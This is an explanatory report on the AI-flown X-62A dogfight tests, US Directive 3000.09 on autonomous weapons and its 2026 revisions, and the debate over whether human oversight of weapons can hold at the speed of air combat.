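# The autonomous weapons debate around the AI-piloted X-62A dogfights

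## What did the X-62A flights show, and what did they leave out?

On 2 May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, spent an hour in the front seat of the X-62A VISTA while software flew it. The aircraft is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force has rebuilt for testing. Over Edwards Air Force Base in California, it fought a mock dogfight (close-range air combat in which each side manoeuvres for a position from which it can fire) against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The Associated Press, which was allowed to watch, reported in *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader for a historic ride*, carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the X-62A flew at more than 550 mph, subjected Kendall to five times the force of gravity and came within 1,000 feet of its opponent.

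After landing, Kendall said he would trust this kind of software to decide whether to launch weapons in war. His remark made a flight-test programme into a test case for the debate on autonomous weapons, which are, roughly, weapons that can select and attack a target with no further human input. Whether the flights are good evidence in that debate depends on what the software did on board, and its job was narrower than a fighter pilot's.

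The Air Force's own account, Hatch and Kozaitis's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, reports that a safety pilot sat behind Kendall and that neither man touched the controls during the flight. That cannot be quite literal, because Kendall told a conference the following week that he started the automation with a button on his stick, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024). He also said that the jet flew 10 or a dozen different set-ups with three versions of the software. Engineers call each version an AI agent, a program that has learned largely in simulation and chooses and commands the aircraft's manoeuvres.

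### How an agent learns to fly

The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2019. Its stated subject is trust in autonomy, and it uses dogfighting as a hard test case because dogfights are fast, dangerous and difficult to reduce to rules. Col. James Valpiani, then commander of the Air Force Test Pilot School, called dogfighting one of the most difficult skills military aviators must master (Defense News, 2024).

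ACE started in simulation. In August 2020 eight teams entered agents in the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran for DARPA. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe one-on-one fights between simulated fighters, with a display that showed each aircraft's health bar and weapon engagement zone (the space in which its weapon could hit). The human finalist, an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", wore a virtual-reality headset meant to give him the same information as the agent. The agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland contractor, beat him 5–0, as APL announced at the time. Unlike a real pilot, the agent did not have to follow the safety rules of air combat training or avoid overstressing the airframe.

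The strongest agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each step the agent takes an action, and the simulator returns the new situation and a reward or penalty. Over many repetitions the agent builds a policy, a mapping from situations to actions that earns the highest total reward. DeMay and colleagues trained their own agents by self-play. The newest version fought frozen earlier versions, meeting the more skilled ones more often. Once it won often enough, the system added a copy of it to the pool of opponents and training continued.

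Training is difficult partly because a dogfight's true score comes only at the end. Designers can award extra points along the way for good behaviour, but DeMay and colleagues warn that this tends to encourage unintended behaviour. They preferred a curriculum, in which the agent masters an easier version of the task and then moves step by step towards the real one.

*Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, gives the most detailed account available of how the agents progress from simulation to flight, though the company is describing its own product. According to Shield AI, the agents fight millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of improving opponents. Engineers then test the software on real aircraft hardware on the ground before supervised flights begin. To qualify for those flights, an agent had to score kills in more than 90% of the bouts in which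 it attacked and be shot down in fewer than 10% of those in which it defended.

On the aircraft, a layer of software from APL connects each agent to the jet, and the agent sends commands as though it were still flying the simulated model. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) lists these commands as stick, rudder and throttle, the same controls a pilot has. Engineers could load a revised agent from a laptop beside the plane, or sometimes after take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

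After a flight, engineers used the data and the pilots' comments to train the agents further. Test pilots complained, for instance, that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb tying closing speed to distance, and the engineers trained the next version under that constraint.

### From simulated opponents to a crewed F-16

AI agents first flew the X-62A between 1 and 16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flights, which ACE shared with the laboratory's own programme on combat beyond visual range. Every opponent was simulated. Four developers supplied ACE's agents. ACE's programme manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, said in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the team met no major problems but found differences from the simulated results.

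The first dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed over two weeks in September 2023, but the Air Force did not disclose them until April 2024. The official release, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), describes a cautious build-up. The agents flew defensively first, then offensively, and finally met the F-16 nose to nose, as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 mph. That was probably the speed at which the two jets closed on each other, though some press reports took it for the X-62A's own speed. The AP reported that the aircraft flew at a little over 550 mph in the following spring's flight.

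Two pilots sat in the X-62A throughout. They watched its systems, switched between agents and could disengage the AI at any moment through an independent control. They never needed to disengage it during the dogfights. Software limits, or "safety trips", also guarded against dangerous speeds, attitudes and distances. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024) quotes a DARPA video in which a team member says that the agents did not violate the training rules.

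Shield AI says two of the limits were a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of at least 1,000 feet. The AP's figure for the separation on Kendall's flight is also 1,000 feet, but a reporter's round number is poor evidence of a breach.

The firmest result of the campaign is that a learned program flew a full-size fighter through violent manoeuvres near another crewed aircraft without anyone having to take over. It flew with two pilots on board and hard-coded limits on what it could do, in an aircraft built for such risks. Valpiani himself said, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, that there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning as fit to fly.

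### What stayed outside the test

No bout involved a real shot. Hefron spoke of "simulated weapons capabilities" in the first flights, Johns Hopkins APL lists "simulated weapons models" among what it built for the series, and DefenseScoop reported that nobody fired live rounds during Kendall's engagements. None mentions a live weapon aboard. Each kill was therefore a model's output, and APL does not explain how the model calculated hits. Kendall described the agents steering the jet into position for a short-range missile or the guns, but he did not describe them making the launch decision he had said he would trust them with.

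The agents also did not have to find or identify a target. Search, an Air Force test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, writes that the agent was given all the data it needed about its adversary, which a combat aircraft would have to work out from its sensors. The adversary's state fits in fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors can produce megabits every second, and they make errors. A radar warning receiver can report threats that do not exist, and an infrared camera can lose a jet that stands out too little against the sky. Search adds that the X-62A had not faced contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. He was presenting his own training tool to help close this gap, so he had some reason to stress it, but a spokesman at Edwards later confirmed the central point. The spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, that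 human operators locked on to the targets in the earlier dogfights while the AI flew the plane.

Officials will not say who won. Hefron cited classification, and Breaking Defense was given "national security" as the reason for withholding the win/loss ratio. Hefron also argued that asking who won misses the nuance of the testing. He has a point, because some bouts began with one jet at a disadvantage, and a simple tally would count those the same as bouts with even starts. Still, the secrecy leaves outsiders with very little to check. The 5–0 score often cited with the X-62A comes from simulated dogfights in 2020 and does not show how the real jet performed three years later.

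The AP reported in May 2024 that some versions of the AI were "already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat", but gave no numbers, starting positions or named source. Kendall called his own engagement "roughly an even fight" against a pilot with two or three thousand hours, and thought the agent would have done better against a less experienced one. Defense One (2024) carries similar comments from him. Brandon Tseng, president of Shield AI, which sells an AI pilot, told TWZ that it wins 99.9% of engagements, but didn't specify whether he meant simulated ones. The AP's and Kendall's accounts are better evidence than Tseng's, and they are broadly consistent. By spring 2024 the best agents could roughly match a good pilot in close manoeuvring and sometimes win, but how often they won is not public.

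The official count is 21 X-62A test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The AP wrote that "about two dozen similar flights" had taken place since the first dogfight. The two counts cover different periods, so if both are right, the X-62A had made around 45 such flights by May 2024. Not all of the 21 were dogfights against a human pilot, since the December 2022 flights had only simulated opponents. Air & Space Forces Magazine placed all 21 before the dogfights began, but the dates in the other reports run up to the month of the dogfights, which makes it more likely that the figure includes at least some of them.

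### Towards weapons in 2026

The Air Force has since been testing what the earlier flights left out. During 2025, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained agents to dodge simulated missiles and flew them on the X-62A (Aerospace America). A test called HAVE HEAT followed in April 2026, using a sensor pod that detects other aircraft by their heat. Over eight flights, the agents made 27 intercepts of a live T-38, a crewed training jet. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs (DefenseScoop, 2026), but in this one the agent steered by what the pod detected in real time and locked on to the target on its own.

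That removes one of the main reservations about the 2023 flights, but others remain. Locking on to a warm object does not establish that it is hostile, and the published accounts describe a single known target and no shot. The Air Force expects to finish installing a radar by the end of 2026 and to start fuller tests in early 2027.

In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying an F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida under VENOM, a programme that converts standard fighters into test aircraft without altering their core software. A pilot on board can move between human and AI control with a switch. DARPA will use these jets in its next programme, which covers combat beyond visual range with several aircraft at once. By September 2026 mock dogfights within visual range had become routine for such systems, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next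 CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

The weapons arrived on a different kind of aircraft, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that the Air Force intends to fly alongside its crewed fighters. Each would cost about a third as much as an F-35A, or somewhat under $28 million. Both initial designs, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, won approval for production in June 2026, and the Air Force wants at least 500 by 2032, according to Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*. ACE was meant to feed into this programme, although Kendall said in 2024 that CCAs would lean towards longer-range attack.

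In July 2026 the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert at a "digital" target, so the missile had nothing physical to hit. It was the first such shot by an American CCA, but Turkish and Australian drones had already fired at real target aircraft in December 2025 (Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*). On 1 December, Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire ... from internal weapons bay* that the YFQ-42A had since fired from its internal weapons bay, also at a digital target.

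A person authorised the July shot. In Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), Anduril's Mark Shushnar said that the company's Lattice software took in a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired as instructed. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same release, however, Gen. Dale White says that CCAs can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

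The two statements are compatible if the human gives the order and the software handles the steps that follow. It is harder to tell how much the order determines, because neither Shushnar nor the Air Force specified what the parameters were, how long an order stays valid or where the target track came from. The Chief of Staff, Gen. Kenneth Wilsbach, declined to give further details of the test, citing operational security.

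## What does US policy require before a machine may use force?

The Air Force's assurance in July 2026 that only a human operator may release a CCA's weapons goes further than Pentagon policy requires. That policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each engagement, though many people believe it does. The phrase appears nowhere in its rules. The directive sorts weapons into classes, requires testing and legal review for all of them, and requires two rounds of approval by three senior officials for some.

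### Who selects the target

US policy classifies weapon systems by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Even a crude program that chose its own targets would meet this definition. Flying skill and machine learning don't affect the classification, so a machine-learned pilot as good as the X-62A's best agents would be semi-autonomous if it attacked only targets a person had selected.

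Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. People often call this a human on the loop. The weapon still counts as autonomous because it will attack if the supervisor does nothing.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The machine may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, choose when to fire and guide the missile in. This is looser than strictly having a human in the loop, because nobody has to approve the shot when it is fired. A pilot may select a particular flight of four enemy jets as a group, but not every jet of a given model.

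Commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of these weapons. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require them to exercise that judgment at the moment of attack. A commander could exercise it when deciding where to send the weapon, for how long and against which targets.

The surrounding rules make the standard more specific. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Its controls must clearly distinguish the operator's actions from the machine's, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon could meet all these requirements and still select its target long after the last human order.

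### Tests, signatures and exemptions

Both classes must undergo realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and, if a weapon uses AI, confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly. Software changes after the weapon enters service require new tests to check that the safety features still work. This retesting would be a heavy burden for a weapon that uses learned agents if engineers revised them as readily as ACE's engineers did.

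Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions also need senior review at two stages. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development, which begins roughly when a programme moves from maturing its technology to engineering the product. Before fielding, the weapon needs approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Vice Chairman, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment.

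At the first stage, the three officials must verify that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets. They also need a credible test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second stage, they review the programme's test results, trained operators, working safeguards, demonstrated ability to correct unintended behaviour quickly, and completed legal review. If the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the weapon falls outside what the officials approved, it must go through both stages again.

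Four kinds of weapon escape senior review, though not testing or legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships, vehicles or aircraft locally against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that select materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations;
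- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against materiel.

In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the four reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts.

### Three aircraft under the rules

The X-62A's 2023 flights, which set off much of the public argument, needed no senior approval under the directive. It excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are, and the jet apparently carried no live weapon. The directive does cover the design and development of autonomous weapons, so ACE could arguably fall under it as early work towards one. Even then, senior review is required only before formal development and before fielding, and the definition of fielding excludes tests and experiments.

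Suppose an armed, uncrewed jet flies the whole fight itself but fires only at an aircraft that its human flight lead has selected. This jet is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even if the lead selects a particular enemy formation and lets the software decide which aircraft to attack first and when to shoot. It still needs tests, a legal review, trained operators and a document recording why it is exempt from senior review.

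A system loses the exemption if its software also contains a mode in which the jet is meant to pick its own targets. The directive then treats the whole system as autonomous, even if the Air Force plans to use that mode rarely. The CCA missile shot looks like a semi-autonomous engagement, but that depends on how broad the undisclosed "pilot-defined parameters" can be. An order to attack any hostile fighter in a block of airspace would be too general to count as a selection, because it names only a class of targets.

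If the same jet chose its own targets after launch, it would be an autonomous weapon and would need senior review before development and again before fielding. If the flight lead could call off the attack, the jet would be operator-supervised, but it would still need both reviews for an offensive mission.

A defensive mission might be exempt from senior review. If the jet, under supervision, shot down missiles aimed at the crewed fighter beside it, the exemption for defending crewed platforms could apply. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles appears broader, because it does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. It is less clear whether the jet could shoot down an enemy fighter that threatened it, because the fighter is equipment but may have a pilot inside, and the directive leaves the definition of "materiel" to the Pentagon's general dictionary. A cautious lawyer would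 send that case to senior review. The argument for exemption also depends on a working link, because a supervisor cannot stop the jet if the enemy has jammed communications.

### What the 2023 revision changed

Most of this structure dates from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which contained the human-judgment standard, the two-stage review and the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. In that version, the same three officials signed at both stages, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whose deputy now signs instead. The 2023 revision added requirements specific to AI, a working group to advise on reviews, and clearer rules on when a modified weapon must return for approval. It also limited engagements by area as well as time.

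The new text changes "human operator" to "operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change does not allow a machine to fill the role.

Other changes did loosen the policy. In 2012 the exemption for local defence covered only crewed platforms and installations. The policy now also exempts the defence of uncrewed vehicles, which is the exemption most useful to a drone wingman. Under the old wording, testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated; now they must provide "sufficient confidence". The new wording may simply be more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a complex weapon will behave against an enemy who adapts.

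The revision also dropped a rule about lost communications. The 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that the weapons would not select and attack new targets by themselves if their communications link failed. The rule was an explicit safeguard against the second aircraft in the example acting like the third when the enemy jammed its radio.

Part of the safeguard remains, because a jet meant to choose targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode and so would need senior review. But the 2012 rule was better for an aircraft that is supposed to fight in heavy jamming. It was an unconditional design requirement, while its replacement relies on classifying the weapon by what its makers intend and on the general duty to minimise failures.

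The waiver is also broader than it was in 2012, when the Deputy Secretary could waive everything in the senior review except the legal review. The current waiver has no such exception. A separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews of the weapons they buy or modify, but the three senior officials might not see the conclusions before a weapon goes into use.

### How much the policy binds

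In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed senior review, and it later refused to discuss individual cases. Perhaps nobody in the department had tried to build a weapon that required review, or perhaps programmes had stayed within the broad exemptions. Either way, the review had no record by then of stopping or changing any weapon.

The directive leaves much of the decision about which weapons need approval to the services. They submit those weapons for review and can ask the working group for advice on whether a given weapon qualifies. Exempt programmes must document why they are exempt, but the department does not have to publish those documents, the outcome of a review or the existence of a waiver. Outsiders cannot tell how the Air Force has classified either of its CCA designs.

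Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, found the revision inadequate in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*. It objected that "appropriate" human judgment falls short of the meaningful human control that campaigners favour, and that a national policy is no substitute for binding international law. The text supports part of the complaint, since the standard is vague, the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, and the directive binds nobody outside the Department of Defense.

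Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 version of the directive, and Michael Horowitz headed the Pentagon office that handled the policy when it was revised. Years before the revision, in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), they argued for a different idea of control with three parts: people make informed, conscious decisions to use a weapon, they know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and they can rely on proper design, testing and training. On that view, a commander can control a weapon without choosing each of its targets, much as a crew controls a homing missile that it can no longer steer.

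This is a good answer to the objection that a human must always be in the loop. It also places great weight on testing, because a commander can make an informed decision about a weapon only if its behaviour is predictable. That is the weak point for aircraft flown by learned agents. Valpiani said in 2024 that there was not yet a way even to certify them as fit to fly. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would also cut funding by two-thirds for the office that must judge whether major weapons have met the testing standards, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

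### The contest over the rules in 2026

In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pressed the department to adopt AI faster and told it to write "any lawful use" terms into its contracts with AI suppliers. Critics, including Human Rights Watch, saw the memo as a retreat from the human-judgment standard. A Secretary could override a directive signed by his deputy, but later events suggest that Hegseth's memo did not override Directive 3000.09. Five months later the President ordered an update of the directive, which implies that it was still in force, and in July the Arms Control Association still described the standard as an established requirement. The critics have a stronger case that the memo changed the department's priorities than that it repealed the standard, since a department under orders to hurry may accept less judgment as "appropriate".

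On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to issue an updated directive and required a review every year after that. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

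The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment." The nearest idea is controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon that chose its own targets under supervision could meet that definition, so the memorandum lets the Pentagon keep the old standard or weaken it. Senior review already placed accountability within the military chain of command. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the memorandum does the same and does not give that role to an outside regulator.

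The deadline was 3 September 2026. No public text of an updated directive had surfaced by early December, and the 2023 version remains the latest available. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update it has not released. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that the existing definitions should be updated rather than replaced, because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The airspace example above suggests that an update would help most by clarifying the line between selecting a group and naming a class, since much depends on that distinction.

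Congress has tried to put parts of the policy into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill for 2027 that would make the review process a legal requirement. The draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the definition requires that they be able to supervise, intervene in or end the system's use of force, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the setting in which the weapon operates.

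Those provisions would go beyond the directive, which permits weapons that nobody supervises during an attack. They would bring the general rule close to requiring a human on the loop, but not in the loop. The committee's text would also require the Pentagon to sort systems into two tiers of risk, keep records of how those systems select targets, and log failures and near misses in a central repository. It would forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

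The text also prohibits autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. A separate bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin had the same prohibition but let the Secretary waive it in extraordinary circumstances if the system's error rate was no worse than a human operator's. Just Security notes that the committee left that waiver out. This removes one way around the prohibition, but its scope remains uncertain because it depends on what "appropriate" means.

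An amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would create a law based on Directive 3000.09. Its practical value would be that the Pentagon, which can rewrite a directive by itself, would need Congress to change the law. A machine could still select and attack targets once the right officials had approved it. The President's memorandum does not order the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Small Wars Journal (2026) therefore overstated both documents when it reported that the amendment would effectively override the memorandum by preventing that removal. The Arms Control Association reads the committee's draft as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons, and notes that it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

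The House version would instead order the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that helps plan operations, develop targets or recommend attacks, even when people operate the weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". It would close a gap. The second aircraft in the example counts as semi-autonomous because the flight lead selects the target, even if the lead only accepts the first name on a list that other software drew up.

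None of this was law when the bill's progress was last clearly reported. On 14 July the Senate voted 50–46 to move towards debating it, too few votes for the motion to pass, and another motion to take it up followed on 27 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include AI safeguards in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The two chambers normally negotiate a compromise and vote on it in December or January, and either set of provisions could be dropped before then.

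## Can officials' promise of human oversight hold at the speed of air combat?

On the day of his flight, Frank Kendall said that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons and that people would always oversee the use of weapons, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. These statements are hard to reconcile. If a person can overrule the software in time, Kendall has not trusted it with much of a decision, but if nobody can, it is unclear what the oversight consists of.

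In December 2023, he had told the Reagan National Defense Forum, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* (2023). He said a person could watch what the AI was doing, but anyone who tried to intervene would lose because the AI acts so much faster. The oversight he promised in May 2024 is therefore very unlikely to have meant a person approving every shot.

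### What survives in a fast fight

A person can oversee a weapon by authorising the mission, choosing the target, approving each shot or aborting an attack that is going wrong. Speed affects these forms of oversight very differently.

At the closest point of the September 2023 dogfights, the two jets were probably little more than a second from meeting. A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and much longer to judge an unfamiliar situation. Requiring a person to approve each shot is therefore unworkable in a close fight, because the chance to fire may pass before the request reaches anyone.

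The speed of air combat doesn't stop a commander from authorising the mission, because that happens before take-off. A human can usually still choose the target, too. A flight lead can pick out an enemy aircraft before the turning starts, much as human operators locked on to the targets in the X-62A's early dogfights. This becomes harder when several aircraft mix together, when new ones arrive or when jamming cuts the radio link.

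A supervisor could not stop a particular burst of gunfire but could call the jet off before its next attack. Kendall is right that interfering is a bad way to win a duel, but a supervisor who realises that the target is an ally would gladly lose the engagement, and with an uncrewed jet would lose only a machine. The harder problem is that a remote supervisor needs a link to the jet, which an enemy could jam. The X-62A's safety pilots sat in the aircraft and faced no jamming.

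Kendall's two statements can both be true if people authorise the mission and choose the target while the software decides when to shoot. People would then have a real role, but a much smaller one than most listeners would take "human oversight" to mean. Kendall has since taken a position that would also give software the choice of target. At a round table in July 2026, after leaving office, he said that once AI is better than a person at "deciding who to kill", and the services are confident of that, they should let it decide (Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026)).

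The speed argument is also weaker outside the dogfight. A missile fired from tens of miles away takes a while to arrive, and a person may have many seconds or even minutes to decide whether to fire it. Kendall himself expected CCAs to lean towards these longer-range attacks. The claim that a human in the loop always loses is based on the most extreme case, though an enemy who needs no human approval would still gain some time.

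Setting limits beforehand is one substitute for live supervision. Kendall recalled in 2026 that whenever his jet sank to its 10,000-foot floor, the AI brought it back up and returned to the manoeuvre, faster than any supervisor could have. But an aircraft cannot measure hostility as it can altitude. In a July 2024 interview for Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024), Kendall acknowledged a "gray space" in the policy over how certain anyone must be that something is a threat before committing a weapon. He also described the policy as "meaningful human control", which is the campaigners' phrase and a stricter standard than the directive sets.

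The people who ran the flights used "trust" in a narrower sense. Hefron, who managed ACE, told reporters that safe operation was the key to the effort so far, because it would give pilots confidence that the AI would function as expected. Valpiani of the Test Pilot School compared the work with the F-16's collision-avoidance system, which takes control from a pilot who is about to crash and has saved several lives (Air & Space Forces Magazine). That system is a good precedent for trusting software to fly but a poor one for trusting it to attack, because avoiding the ground, unlike attacking, rarely requires deliberation.

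### The objections and their replies

Reporters paired Kendall's remarks with warnings from humanitarian bodies that were not about the X-62A. The AP quoted a general statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, on "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software". Task & Purpose's *An AI-piloted F-16 flew the Air Force's top leader in a dogfight* added a joint appeal that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, had issued in October 2023, six months before the Air Force disclosed the dogfights. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, also objects to a whole class of weapons, which does not include an unarmed test jet. These arguments therefore apply to the armed aircraft that may follow the X-62A.

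Guterres and Spoljaric insisted that humans keep control of life-and-death decisions. Stop Killer Robots fears what it calls "digital dehumanisation". On this view, a machine that selects a person for death treats that person as a pattern of sensor readings, and this is wrong even when the machine picks the right target.

A few days after his flight, Kendall said that computers don't get tired or scared, and he acknowledged that American forces had made serious mistakes in their counterterrorism campaigns (Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight* (2024)). If software would kill fewer of the wrong people, insisting on a human decision would mean more innocent deaths. This is a serious argument, but it will persuade only people who think outcomes settle the question, and there is no evidence yet that software would do better. The X-62A's agents could roughly match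 a good pilot at manoeuvring, but that doesn't show whether they could judge whom to attack.

A more practical worry is that software cannot reliably apply the law of war. In *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch gives the two main tests: attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, and the harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. Kendall told Breaking Defense that the rules were known and that he thought the services knew how to impose them on their systems. He may be right about some rules, such as a ban on firing outside a given area. But experts in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a May 2026 CNN report by Lyngaas, said that AI is not ready to weigh civilian lives against military gain and should never have that job.

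But the weapon doesn't have to do the weighing if a commander does it beforehand and sends the weapon only where the answer is clear. The ICRC's own proposals rely partly on this idea. It works for a short mission over a battlefield the commander understands, but it works less well the longer the weapon operates and the more the situation can change.

Kendall himself raised the question of who is responsible for a mistake. "You don't enforce laws against machines; you enforce them against people," he said in December 2023, as Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for AI in war, Air Force secretary says* (2023) reported. Seven months later he was still asking whether those people were the user, the designer, the tester or someone in the chain of command. The Pentagon says responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command.

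That reply covers a commander who uses a weapon recklessly, but it is less convincing when everyone has behaved sensibly. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, the drones hunt them one by one, and the attack breaks the law. It is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is to blame. Discussing a bombing error with CNN, Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the Joint Chiefs, suggested asking whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. A court could apply that standard to a fighter jet too, but only if investigators could find out how the software normally behaved and what the commander knew about it.

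The last objection is that supervision becomes nominal, and Kendall's own remarks lend support to it. If intervening means losing, commanders will train supervisors not to intervene. According to Defense Daily, he also expected human supervisors and automation to manage hundreds of aircraft and their weapons against as many targets, but one person could not follow that many fights. In February 2024, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told The Washington Times that he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision, though someone would always be accountable.

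Defenders of the promise can point out that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have long had automatic modes for threats too fast or numerous for people to handle. Kendall's 2026 proposal was better than this appeal to precedent. He wanted the Air Force to put operators through intensive simulation and check whether their interventions were necessary, which would let the service measure whether supervision is real. Critics would have much less to complain about if supervisors caught most of the errors planted in the simulations without losing most of the fights, but officials should stop using the word "oversight" if supervisors caught almost none.

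### An easier case than bombing?

Air-to-air combat avoids many of these difficulties. A fighter jet is a military object wherever it is, there are few civilians at 20,000 feet, and a commander can close a block of airspace more easily than a city. The software would rarely have to weigh the value of a target against the harm to bystanders.

The difficult part of air combat is often identifying the other aircraft, and the X-62A's dogfights left that part out. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes, which carried the Aegis system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as a missile and destroyed it, killing both crewmen. People were involved in both decisions, so neither case proves that machines are worse. Even against a real enemy, there are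 a few legal judgments to make. For instance, it is unlawful to attack aircrew who have parachuted from an aircraft in distress.

Bombing is harder because a target can look the same from above after its status has changed. In February 2026 an American strike hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 165 people, many of them children. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that the military had failed to update a database to reflect that the school was no longer inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, as it had been until 2016 at the latest (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). In May the Pentagon was still investigating, and it was not clear whether AI was involved. But a commander had approved the strike, so human approval did not prevent the mistake.

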